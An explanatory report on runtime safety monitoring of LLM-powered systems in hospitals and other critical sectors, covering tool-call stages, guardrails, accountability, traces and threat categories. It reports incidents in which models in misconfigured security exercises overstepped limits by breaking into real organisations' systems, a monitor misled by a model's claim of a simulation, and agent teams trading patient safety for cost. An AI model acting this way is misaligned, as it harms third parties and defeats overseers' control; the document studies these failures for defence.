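# Runtime safety monitoring of software built on large language models in critical sectors

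## The parts of an LLM-powered system and who answers for each

Runtime safety monitoring means watching software while people use it, judging whether something unsafe is happening, and stopping or correcting it in time. Hospitals, banks, utilities and public bodies now need it for LLM-powered systems, in which a large language model (LLM) works with prompts, data sources, tools, ordinary code and people. These sectors count as critical because a failure in them can do severe harm, which is often hard to reverse and spreads to people who never chose the software, such as a patient whose doctor uses it to draft prescriptions. Not all hospital software is critical; an LLM that rewrites the canteen menu, for example, carries little of this risk.

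A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it, one fragment at a time. Its developer shapes its behaviour through training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers (the weights) using very large collections of text. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. The model only returns text, so it needs other software to open a medical record or order a drug. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, describes this process in five steps. First, the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. Second, the model returns a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Third, the application's own code runs the tool. Fourth, the application sends the result back to the model. Fifth, the model returns either a final answer or more tool calls. Running the tool is the most important step for safety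 because ordinary code can check the model's request before carrying it out.

### One request through a hospital assistant

A hypothetical hospital assistant reads a patient's record, drafts a reply to the patient's message and prepares a prescription renewal for a physician to sign. Its parts exist. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that Duke's Scout platform answers a clinician's question about a single patient's record and links every claim to its source data. The paper names Stanford's ChatEHR as the closest published analogue. Utah goes further on renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the company Doctronic to use AI to process 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has prescribed.

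The example includes a physician's signature for two reasons. The first is that state and federal laws do not ordinarily let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements for its pilot, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The second is the early data from that pilot. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The remaining 28% of cases went to a physician for a decision, TechTarget reported. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6% of all cases. That rate is high enough to justify requiring a signature, even though the sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and a disagreement is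 not the same as a harm.

Suppose a patient writes that she is running out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure tablet, and mentions a dry cough that began some weeks ago. Dry cough is a well-known side effect of lisinopril, so a good reply would point out the possible connection instead of renewing the drug for 90 days without mentioning the cough. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of such a request into eight numbered stages.

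The physician opens the message and asks the assistant to deal with it (Stage 1). The client, the ordinary program that coordinates the work, requests a list of available tools from a tool service (Stage 2). The service returns tools for reading the record, searching the hospital's prescribing guidance, saving a draft reply and preparing a renewal. Zhang and colleagues assume that this exchange uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, though their argument does not depend on it. The client then combines the hospital's standing instructions, the physician's request, the patient's message and the tool descriptions into one prompt and sends it to the model (Stage 3). In a side branch that Zhang and colleagues label 3\*, the model may also draw on retrieved documents or a memory of earlier sessions.

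The model returns a tool plan (Stage 4), perhaps a call to read the medication list and the latest blood tests. The client executes the calls and gathers the results (Stage 5). Stages 3, 3\*, 4 and 5 can loop. For example, a kidney test from fourteen months ago may lead to a search of the guidance, which may then lead to a call that puts an unsigned renewal in the physician's queue. When the loop ends, the client assembles a final prompt (Stage 6), the model returns its final response (Stage 7), and the client delivers it (Stage 8). The physician then edits the draft and signs or rejects the renewal. This review happens after Stage 8, so a team that monitors only the eight stages will not record whether the physician caught any errors.

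### Where a monitor can observe and intervene

A monitor is a component that observes the running system and checks whether something is unsafe. It uses the trace, the ordered record of what the system received, retrieved, generated and did during one task. The table shows where a monitor can observe the system in the hospital example.

| Stage | What a monitor can observe | What the software can do about it |
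|---|---|---|
| 1. User prompt | The physician's request and the patient's message | Block it, or strip out hidden characters |
| 2. Tool lookup | The tools on offer and their descriptions | Withhold tools that this task does not need |
| 3. Combined prompt | The full text going to the model | Limit its length; remove other patients' data |
| 3\*. Retrieval and memory | Which documents came back, from where, how recent; any write to memory | Drop an untrusted document; refuse the write |
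| 4. Tool plan | The proposed tool and its values: drug, dose, days of supply | Refuse the call, correct it, or hold it for approval |
| 5. Execution | The results and their format | Keep a malformed result out of the next prompt |
| 6. Final prompt | The evidence behind the answer | Remove or reorder material |
| 7. Final response | The draft reply | Block it, rewrite it, or ask for another |
| 8. Delivery | What reached the physician, and when | Attach a warning or the source passages |

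The most valuable place for a check is between Stages 4 and 5, before the system has acted. A check at Stage 7 can still stop a bad reply, but by then the renewal is already in the queue.

Everything in the middle column passes through the client as text or data, but the model's internal workings do not. One of the signals Zhang and colleagues recommend is a gradual shift in the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. A hospital that rents a model over the internet normally has no access to these hidden states, so it cannot use that signal.

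Commercial products offer checks at several of these points. A guardrail usually means a monitor on inputs or outputs combined with an automatic response, such as blocking or rewriting. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four intervention points on its Foundry service: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. The two tool points are still in preview. The Python toolkit described in Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* covers the same four and allows more responses. The programmer's check can allow, block, redact or retry, and it can defer a tool call until someone approves it, which suits a prescription well.

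An enabled guardrail does not prove that all its checks are running. On Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent (a system in which the model plans steps and calls tools) completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. Some checks work for models but have no effect on agents, including groundedness, which tests whether an answer follows from its source material. A builder could add groundedness to the hospital assistant's guardrail and see it listed in the configuration, even though the check never runs.

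Good design can make some checks unnecessary. OpenAI advises programmers not to have the model fill in values the application already has. If the client takes the patient's identity from the physician's open chart, the model cannot prepare a renewal for the wrong patient.

### Who controls what, and who can see it

At least four parties are involved in the assistant. The developer trains and supplies the model. The application builder writes the prompts, connects the tools and sets the guardrails. The deployer, here the hospital, runs the system, and the physician uses it. One organisation can fill two of these roles. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, for example, both built Scout and operates it.

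The developer controls the weights, the training data and the release of new versions, and has the best view of the model's internals, but it sees little of what happens in the hospital. Developers do not learn how customers use a model unless deployers monitor that use and share what they find, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The builder can record almost every step in the table above, but can usually say little about why the model produced a given output.

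The deployer decides which records the system can access, who may use it, how much it may do without approval, and what happens after an incident. These choices can matter as much as the model. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) addressed whether Doctronic's pilot should depend on access to the patient's health record. Without that record, a prescription renewal system could not find a kidney test from fourteen months ago, whichever model it used.

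The patient controls no part of the system. The physician sees the draft and decides whether to sign it, but usually doesn't see the prompts, tool calls or model versions behind it. Citations like Scout's let a busy reader check a claim against the record in seconds. Without them, the physician can judge only whether the draft sounds right.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes exactly one accountable party for each component. Its example is a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions planted in text. The model provider answers for how susceptible the model is to such attacks and for documenting this. The cloud platform answers for isolating one customer's processes from another's. The application developer answers for the input checks and access limits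 that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could access, and its incident procedures.

This is a sensible way to assign repairs, but it does less to settle who would notice the leak, because the evidence is mostly in the trace, which the builder and deployer hold, while part of the cause is in the model. The parties' interests also differ. *Responsibility for AI* (Norhashim, 2026), summarising a Singapore roundtable, reports that developers may want to limit their liability for how others use a model and to protect their intellectual property, while deployers want to innovate and open new markets. There is also no agreed set of roles. CoSAI describes eight, while the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) builds on a scheme that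 spreads 247 control objectives across five. Participants in NIST's workshops were still asking who should do the monitoring.

Accountability also depends on how independently the system acts. CoSAI grades agents from L0, which only provide information, to L5, which make decisions across domains with human review afterwards. The hospital assistant is around L2, where a person approves each action before the system takes it. At that level, CoSAI holds the application developer mainly accountable for the agent's behaviour, and the developer has to make the approval step work. If routine renewals no longer needed a signature, the assistant would move to about L4, with people handling only the exceptions. The provider of the agent platform would then share that accountability, and the hospital would remain accountable for setting the boundaries.

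### Renting the model or running it

Most limits on what a deployer can see or choose come from renting a hosted model. The deployer sends prompts to someone else's servers and gets text back. It usually cannot see the weights or the training data, and it has limited say over updates.

Under the terms in Microsoft's *Model retirements*, a model's weights stay fixed once it reaches general availability on Foundry, which suits a hospital that has tested one particular version. But Microsoft normally retires that version 18 months after launch and grants no extensions, so the hospital can't keep it indefinitely. Customers get at least 60 days' notice and can test the replacement about 90 days before retirement, though a security or compliance problem can shorten the notice. On a standard deployment, the customer can upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade only at retirement, or refuse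 automatic upgrades, in which case the system stops working at retirement.

Operators cannot always test a replacement model under the deployment type they use before an upgrade. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of gpt-4o and upgraded standard deployments to gpt-5.1, which it had not previously offered under that deployment type. A hospital on a standard deployment could have tried gpt-5.1 beforehand only by using a different deployment type.

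Some hospitals run models on their own machines instead. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one such system at a Japanese university hospital. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that several open-source models could accurately retrieve patient-specific facts without sending any data to outside systems. The models also made clinically significant errors, so the study recommends using them to support clinicians, not as autonomous decision-makers. A hospital that runs a model locally can decide when to change versions and, because it has the weights, can inspect hidden states. Running the model locally does not by itself reveal what the training data contained, and the hospital takes on the maintenance and security work that a vendor would otherwise do.

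### From a safe model to a justified claim

Three terms distinguish these responsibilities. Model-level safety is safe behaviour that the developer trains into the model and tests independently of any particular use, such as a tendency not to invent laboratory results. An application-level control is a check or limit that the builder or deployer places around the model, such as code that rejects any renewal longer than 90 days. System-level assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe in its setting. In the older engineering sense used in IEC 61508, a safety standard, a safe system "functions correctly or fails in a predictable manner".

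The work behind assurance also comes in distinct kinds, as the case of the patient with the cough shows. Logging stores her message, the tool calls and the draft. Monitoring compares them and flags that the draft renews lisinopril without mentioning the cough. (Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of a system after deployment.) Runtime enforcement checks the proposed renewal against a rule before the client carries it out, and blocks or changes the renewal if it breaks the rule. A hospital can have complete logs but no monitor, or an excellent monitor whose alarms don't stop any renewals. Assurance is the argument that these measures, together with the physician, keep harmful renewals acceptably rare. It requires figures for how often the monitor misses a bad draft and how often a tired physician signs one anyway.

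Some of the evidence for that argument has to come from outside the hospital, starting with how the developer chose the model, a step that developers seem to handle poorly. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on pre-trained models, surveyed 86 practitioners and compared their concerns with 874 reported incidents. The developers were generally aware of safety problems but often did too little about them, especially when preparing a project and selecting a model. Poor documentation was one of the obstacles. A hospital that buys an assistant from such a developer should probably assume that nobody has yet tested the model for the way the hospital will use it.

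## Why a well-aligned model does not make a safe system

A model is well aligned when it reliably follows the intentions of its developer and users and refuses clearly harmful requests. A hospital assistant built on such a model can still harm a patient. For example, renewing lisinopril for 90 days is right for most people who take it but dangerous for a woman who has just become pregnant, because drugs of this type can injure the fetus. If the antenatal clinic keeps its notes in a separate system that the model can't read, the model will draft the same renewal for her as for anyone else. Better training could at most teach the model to ask whether a patient is pregnant before drafting the renewal.

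### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this problem is general. In their view, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their leading example is phishing. Like any other email, a phishing email may mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. If it tries to judge each request without that information, it will help some attackers and turn away some honest marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong at the receiving end, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

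Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than the title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, and people who misuse models often have good reason to hide what they are doing. They think the claim applies less strongly to accidents, and they exclude over-reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they accept that studying the model makes sense. They also accept that some content, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, is harmful however it is used, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it.

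Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others around it. He argued that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either kind don't help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. They differ on how often the model lacks the deciding fact, which depends on who is using it. A phisher withholds that fact, whereas a hospital has every reason to supply it and could connect the antenatal notes to the assistant. The argument from hidden context is therefore weaker for a hospital than for a criminal. The hospital still has work to do, because the builder and the deployer decide whether those notes reach the prompt.

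### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names two kinds of safety work. In upstream safety, developers of general-purpose models test what a model can do, have experts attack it, and retrain it when they find problems, mostly without reference to any particular use. Downstream safety, an engineering practice that dates from about 1950, starts from a hazard in a known setting, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and works back to the faults that could cause it.

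Their example of why the setting matters is the same humanoid robot working in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, the robot may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

The two traditions also work with very different failure rates. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while in upstream tests, jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) have succeeded at rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether this gap matters depends on the use. A jailbreak is a serious concern in a public chatbot but a minor one in a tool that only a hospital's own physicians can access.

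Certifying a general-purpose language model as safe for all uses would probably be hard. The car safety standard ISO 26262 similarly lets engineers analyse a component without specifying the vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, which might drive one wheel or a whole axle, because the analysis has to cover every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

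A developer's findings about its model are still useful to a hospital, but someone has to work out what they mean for that hospital. If the developer reports that the model does worse on material unlike its training data, the hospital has to determine whether its own abbreviations, drug names and note formats are unlike that data, and which of the resulting mistakes could hurt someone. McDermid and colleagues regard developing a systematic method for this as an open research problem.

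### Missing context, tools and data

The effect of a model's surroundings on safety can partly be measured. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, which differed only in the material supplied with each question. A radiologist had labelled every answer option in advance, so the researchers could count dangerous mistakes as well as wrong answers. They called a wrong answer a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. They called such an error dangerously overconfident if the model mostly chose the same option when asked repeatedly.

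| Condition | What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | A short explanation by a radiologist who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflict evidence | The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | Passages from one search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
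| Agentic retrieval | A report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | As many retrieved passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

As the second row shows, supplying the missing context in an explanation averaging 34 words removed more than three-quarters of the high-risk errors, with no change to any model.

The retrieval rows show that combining a model with tools and data can affect accuracy and safety differently. Moving from standard to agentic retrieval raised accuracy by about two points, but also raised high-risk errors and returned dangerous overconfidence to the closed-book level. A hospital choosing between the two on accuracy alone would have picked the one with more high-risk errors. The distracting sentence had a similar effect on a smaller scale, lowering accuracy by less than two points while raising high-risk errors by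 about a third.

Wind and colleagues go further and describe clinical safety as a property of the deployment. They base this on a calculation in which the deployment condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family (Llama or Qwen, for example) for only 8%. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the condition effect comes from two conditions that no hospital could deploy, since they rely on an explanation written with knowledge of the answer. Across the other four conditions, high-risk errors ranged only from 9.6% to 12.0%. The 8% also excludes differences between small and large models of the same family, which are part of the nearly half of the variation that neither factor accounts for.

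The labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist, who had not seen the first set, agreed on about 60% of the high-risk labels. The study is good evidence that accuracy and safety can diverge in text-based radiology questions, but it does not establish that the choice of model matters less than the deployment.

### Configuration

Two systems can run the same model with different safeguards switched on, which became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, covers a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned. In October, 14% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

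Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send prompts to the model. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. If so, configuration explains little of Claude's error rate, which stems mainly from the model or the information it drew on. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate study, reported that 29% of answers to its generic English prompts were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could have meaningfully misled a voter.

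Anthropic's response matters to deployers even if it does not explain the errors. A county election office that builds its own voter assistant will normally use the developer interface. The office cannot assume that the consumer product's protections also apply there, so it has to find out which ones are active and replace the rest.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which misconfiguration did real damage. An outside partner had built security exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products. They gained unauthorised access to real organisations'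 systems.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September it no longer accepted this explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from partway through each incident with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company and assumed, almost without question, that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

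Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the exercises as intended. But the setup mistake would have been only a minor finding if the models had stopped at the first clear signs that a system was real, so each incident required both faults.

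### The case for work on the model

The same incidents are also the best argument for improving models. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the scenario as a test and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The setup was the same, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic suspects that extra alignment training explains some of the improvement, though it found no single root cause for the original behaviour.

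Deployers write rules for situations they have thought of. When an unforeseen situation arises, or someone has set up a control wrongly, the model's own judgement may be the only protection left. Training the model also reaches every customer at once, including hospitals whose software comes from developers like those Gao and colleagues interviewed, who were aware of safety problems but slow to act on them.

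A further reason is that many monitors are language models. One type of Anthropic monitor reads a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Models with better judgement would improve both the monitor and the system it watches.

Training is still not sufficient. A 30% rate of severe harm in a bad situation is very high, and the figure is uncertain because the test was a simulation and the models described it as one in their reasoning. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Controls outside the model did better. In Anthropic's retrospective checks, its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught these behaviours. Anthropic is assessing its own products, although it has agreed to an independent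 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### Many steps and many agents

An agent may take dozens of actions to complete one task, and small failure rates add up. If each action fails with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 0.1% failure rate and 50 actions, this is about 4.9%. A hospital that ran 200 such tasks a day would see a failure in about ten of them. At 500 actions per task, the chance rises to 39%. To reduce the chance of failure in a 50-action task to 0.1%, the failure rate per action would have to fall to about one in 50,000.

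Real failures are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few tasks, the share of tasks that fail is lower. In the extreme case, 0.1% of tasks fail at every step and the rest have no failures. Whatever the pattern, the share of failed tasks cannot exceed 50 × 0.1%, or 5%, so the 4.9% calculated for independent failures is close to the worst case for that average rate.

The larger worry is that the average failure rate may rise in long tasks, where errors can carry forward. For example, a dose misread at the third action becomes an input to the fourth. A failure rate measured on single questions or short tasks may therefore understate the rate in long ones.

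A check between actions that stops nine out of ten failing actions cuts the 4.9% to about 0.5% if its misses are spread evenly.

Splitting the work among several agents creates a different problem, because each may leave safety to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine (one project manager and eight coders), all using the same Claude model. The study repeated this with five models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

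One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to 1,000 dollars a patient. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge cost 500. No program could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the program failed to meet. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to 1,445 dollars even if nobody else is treated.

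The teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points below the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the two weakest models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A builder could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or from tests of the team on another task. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found the general pattern across 12 tasks.

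Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice missed patients, and to attempt a repair when they did notice. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The link between these behaviours and the gap was weaker for the news recommender.

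Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone. A hospital that follows the popular design of adding a second agent to check the first may therefore gain little unless one of them is responsible for the final result.

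The evidence has limits. All five models came from Anthropic, and the researchers had one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label the agents' behaviour after telling it how each run had turned out. The jobs also forced a choice between safety and money, which many real tasks do not.

### Reliance on the output

The hospital relies on physicians to catch any remaining errors before they sign the drafts. How well this works depends on how carefully they read, which can change when the model improves. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a harmful mistake and physicians catch 80% of these mistakes, so 1% of drafts reach patients with one. A better model makes harmful mistakes in only 2% of drafts, but physicians now see few errors, begin to trust the drafts, and catch only 40% of the mistakes. The share of drafts that reach patients with a harmful mistake rises to 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but they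 show how improving the model can make the whole system less safe.

Professionals sometimes sign documents they have not checked. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which a New York attorney filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

A model's confidence does little to help the reader spot errors. In the radiology study, the models' average confidence without supporting evidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. A second opinion from another model also helps less than one might expect. When Wind and colleagues had groups of three models vote without evidence, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions. The figure was 9% for one group of large models using standard retrieval. McDermid and colleagues would call this a common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate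 safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. They warn that two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations.

### The runtime contract and its evidence

Ng and colleagues conclude from cases like the invented citations that developers and researchers have put safety in the wrong place. They argue that safety should be a runtime contract: a set of conditions that the software around the model (the "harness") enforces regardless of what the model does. The harness would block dangerous actions and would not accept a task as finished without proof that other software can check. They base this argument on five mismatches between training and deployment, which they say greater scale cannot remove.

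1. Training optimises a statistical estimate of what people prefer, and a model can learn to exploit errors in the estimate. A requirement for human approval before a command runs is an explicit rule, and breaches of it are visible.
2. Training covers a limited set of examples, while users send requests that no set anticipates. A list of permitted tools works the same way on unfamiliar input.
3. A model's account of its own reasoning may be false. A tamper-evident record of its actions can be checked.
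4. A fluent answer can cite a source that does not exist. Ordinary software can look the source up.
5. Training is a single layer of defence. If an attack defeats it, nothing stands behind it unless the builder has added further layers.

The list is more convincing for actions than for text. Code can refuse any renewal longer than 90 days, but nobody can write a complete rule for which side effects a reply should mention. Noticing the connection between lisinopril and a dry cough therefore takes judgement, from the model, a monitor or a physician. Ng and colleagues accept that tasks without a checkable standard fall outside the contract. For those tasks, they would require a person to approve any action that cannot safely be repeated, which brings back the problem of reliance.

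The fifth mismatch also rests on the assumption that the layers fail independently. Layers built on similar models may not, as the voting groups and the monitor that accepted a false simulation claim showed.

Ng and colleagues argue that research has neglected the harness. They searched the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2023 to 2025, and found 8 to 12 times as many papers on training as on deployment controls. They describe the counts as estimates, since a title may not reveal what a paper is about and some of the conference pages loaded incompletely. The choice of conferences is a larger limitation, because machine-learning conferences are where one would expect to find work on training, while much work on permissions, isolation and monitoring appears at security and software engineering conferences or in company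 documentation. Ng and colleagues observe that several of the best-known deployment tools appeared mainly outside the proceedings they searched. The ratio probably reflects the interests of one research community fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how much work on deployment controls exists.

According to a survey of 52 publicly reported incidents between March 2016 and January 2026, a working harness could have fully prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11. The survey attributed only one, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to a problem with the model's goals.

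Ng and colleagues made these judgements themselves, knowing the outcome of each incident. Naming a control that would have stopped a known accident is much easier than choosing that control beforehand without also blocking useful work. The sample also leaves out most of the successes of training, because a harmful request that a well-trained model refuses rarely makes the news.

The survey also does not examine whether a better model would have prevented the same incidents. Under its rule, all four of Anthropic's cases would count as preventable by the harness, because isolation would have stopped them. Under a rule based on the model's judgement, all four could plausibly count as preventable by a better model too. Ng and colleagues treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern and do not claim to have proved the cause of each incident. A stronger test would run the same model on the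 same tasks with and without a given control, and count both the failures the control stopped and the safe actions it blocked.

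## Recording what the system does

An investigator who wants to know why a patient received the wrong drug depends on what the software recorded at the time. Running the model again will not explain the error, because the same input can produce a different output and the supplier may have retired that version. The record, called a trace, is therefore the main evidence about any single failure. A hospital also needs traces to estimate how often its monitors miss a failure.

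### What a trace must hold

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system that uses an assistant to draft visit notes. Months after launch, its safety office notices late follow-up of abnormal test results, often for patients whose clinicians had used the assistant. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the office needs to know which version was running at each visit, which prompt template it used, and how often clinicians accepted a draft with almost no edits. According to the paper, many current deployments scatter these details across vendor documents, record-system settings, tracking tools and email threads.

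*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a fuller record for every action an agent takes. It covers the action the model proposed, the verdict of each check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the data behind it and the software versions. If one agent passed the work to another, the record also shows who asked whom. The table below fills in most of these fields for a version of the lisinopril renewal in which the assistant overlooks the patient's cough. All the details are invented.

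| Time | Event | What the trace holds | What nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Request | Physician 212; the patient's message, including the cough | Did the assistant ever receive the report of a cough? |
| 09:14:02 | Versions | Model version, prompt template 14, guardrail settings 6 | Was this the system the hospital had tested? |
| 09:14:05 | Tool call and result | Read medications and blood tests; last kidney test 14 months old | Did the assistant look for the test, and what came back? |
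| 09:14:08 | Retrieval | Prescribing guidance, document 37, its author, date and rank | Was the guidance out of date, or had someone tampered with it? |
| 09:14:12 | Proposed action | Renew lisinopril 10 mg for 90 days | Did the error start with the model or with other software? |
| 09:14:12 | Monitor verdicts | 90-day limit: pass. Side-effect monitor: no flag | Did the monitor miss the problem, or did it never run? |
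| 09:14:13 | Execution | Unsigned 90-day renewal placed in the queue | Did the software do what the model proposed? |
| 09:16:40 | Approval | Physician 212 signed 21 seconds after opening; draft as shown; no edits | Who approved it, and what was on the screen? |
| 09:16:42 | Effect | Pharmacy accepted the order; reply sent to patient | Did the error reach the patient, and can anyone still recall it? |

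The trace should record a monitor's passing verdicts as well as its alarms. If the software logged only alarms, the trace would look the same whether the monitor missed the cough or never ran. As in the Foundry example, a check can appear in the configuration and never run.

Records of approvals need more detail than a yes or no. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent can use a single approval several times if it retries a task or resumes after a crash. They therefore record how many times the agent has acted on each approval. Without that count, one approval could produce two orders and the trace would not show why.

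Existing traces often lack approvals. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recorded agent runs through a rule checker. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the checker could do little more than flag risky kinds of action. It caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

They also measured how much the missing fields matter. They planted faults in 120 simulated runs and had a program work backwards through the records to find the step where each fault began. It found the exact step in 98.3% of runs with their full records, but in only 10.8% with records modelled on a common industry format. When the full records lacked the links between each piece of text and its origin, the program found the step in 48.3% of runs. When they lacked only the data on approvals and saved states, it found the step in 65.0%.

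The 98.3% figure is probably too optimistic, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and built their record format to capture faults of those kinds. The drops are more useful, since they suggest that investigators most need the field that records each text's origin.

The trace takes little storage if it points to long documents instead of copying them. It can identify each document by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if the text changes. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes. At that size, a hospital running 200 tasks a day with 50 recorded actions each would produce about 5 megabytes a day, or 2 gigabytes a year. The full prompts and documents take far more space, and screenshots take even more.

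### Fourteen threats and their signals

A trace built only for reconstructing errors may lack information a security team needs. Zhang and colleagues instead start from fourteen categories of threat that arise after deployment. For each category, they name the signals worth logging and the stages of the request where those signals appear. The table gives one signal for each category.

| Threat | What happens | One signal to log |
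|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Outside text redirects the model | Source and hash of each retrieved passage |
| Adversarial inputs | Disguised input gets past filters | Number of invisible characters |
| Response manipulation | A series of turns gradually steers the answers | Safety score of each turn |
| Denial of service | Requests use up computing capacity | Tool calls per request |
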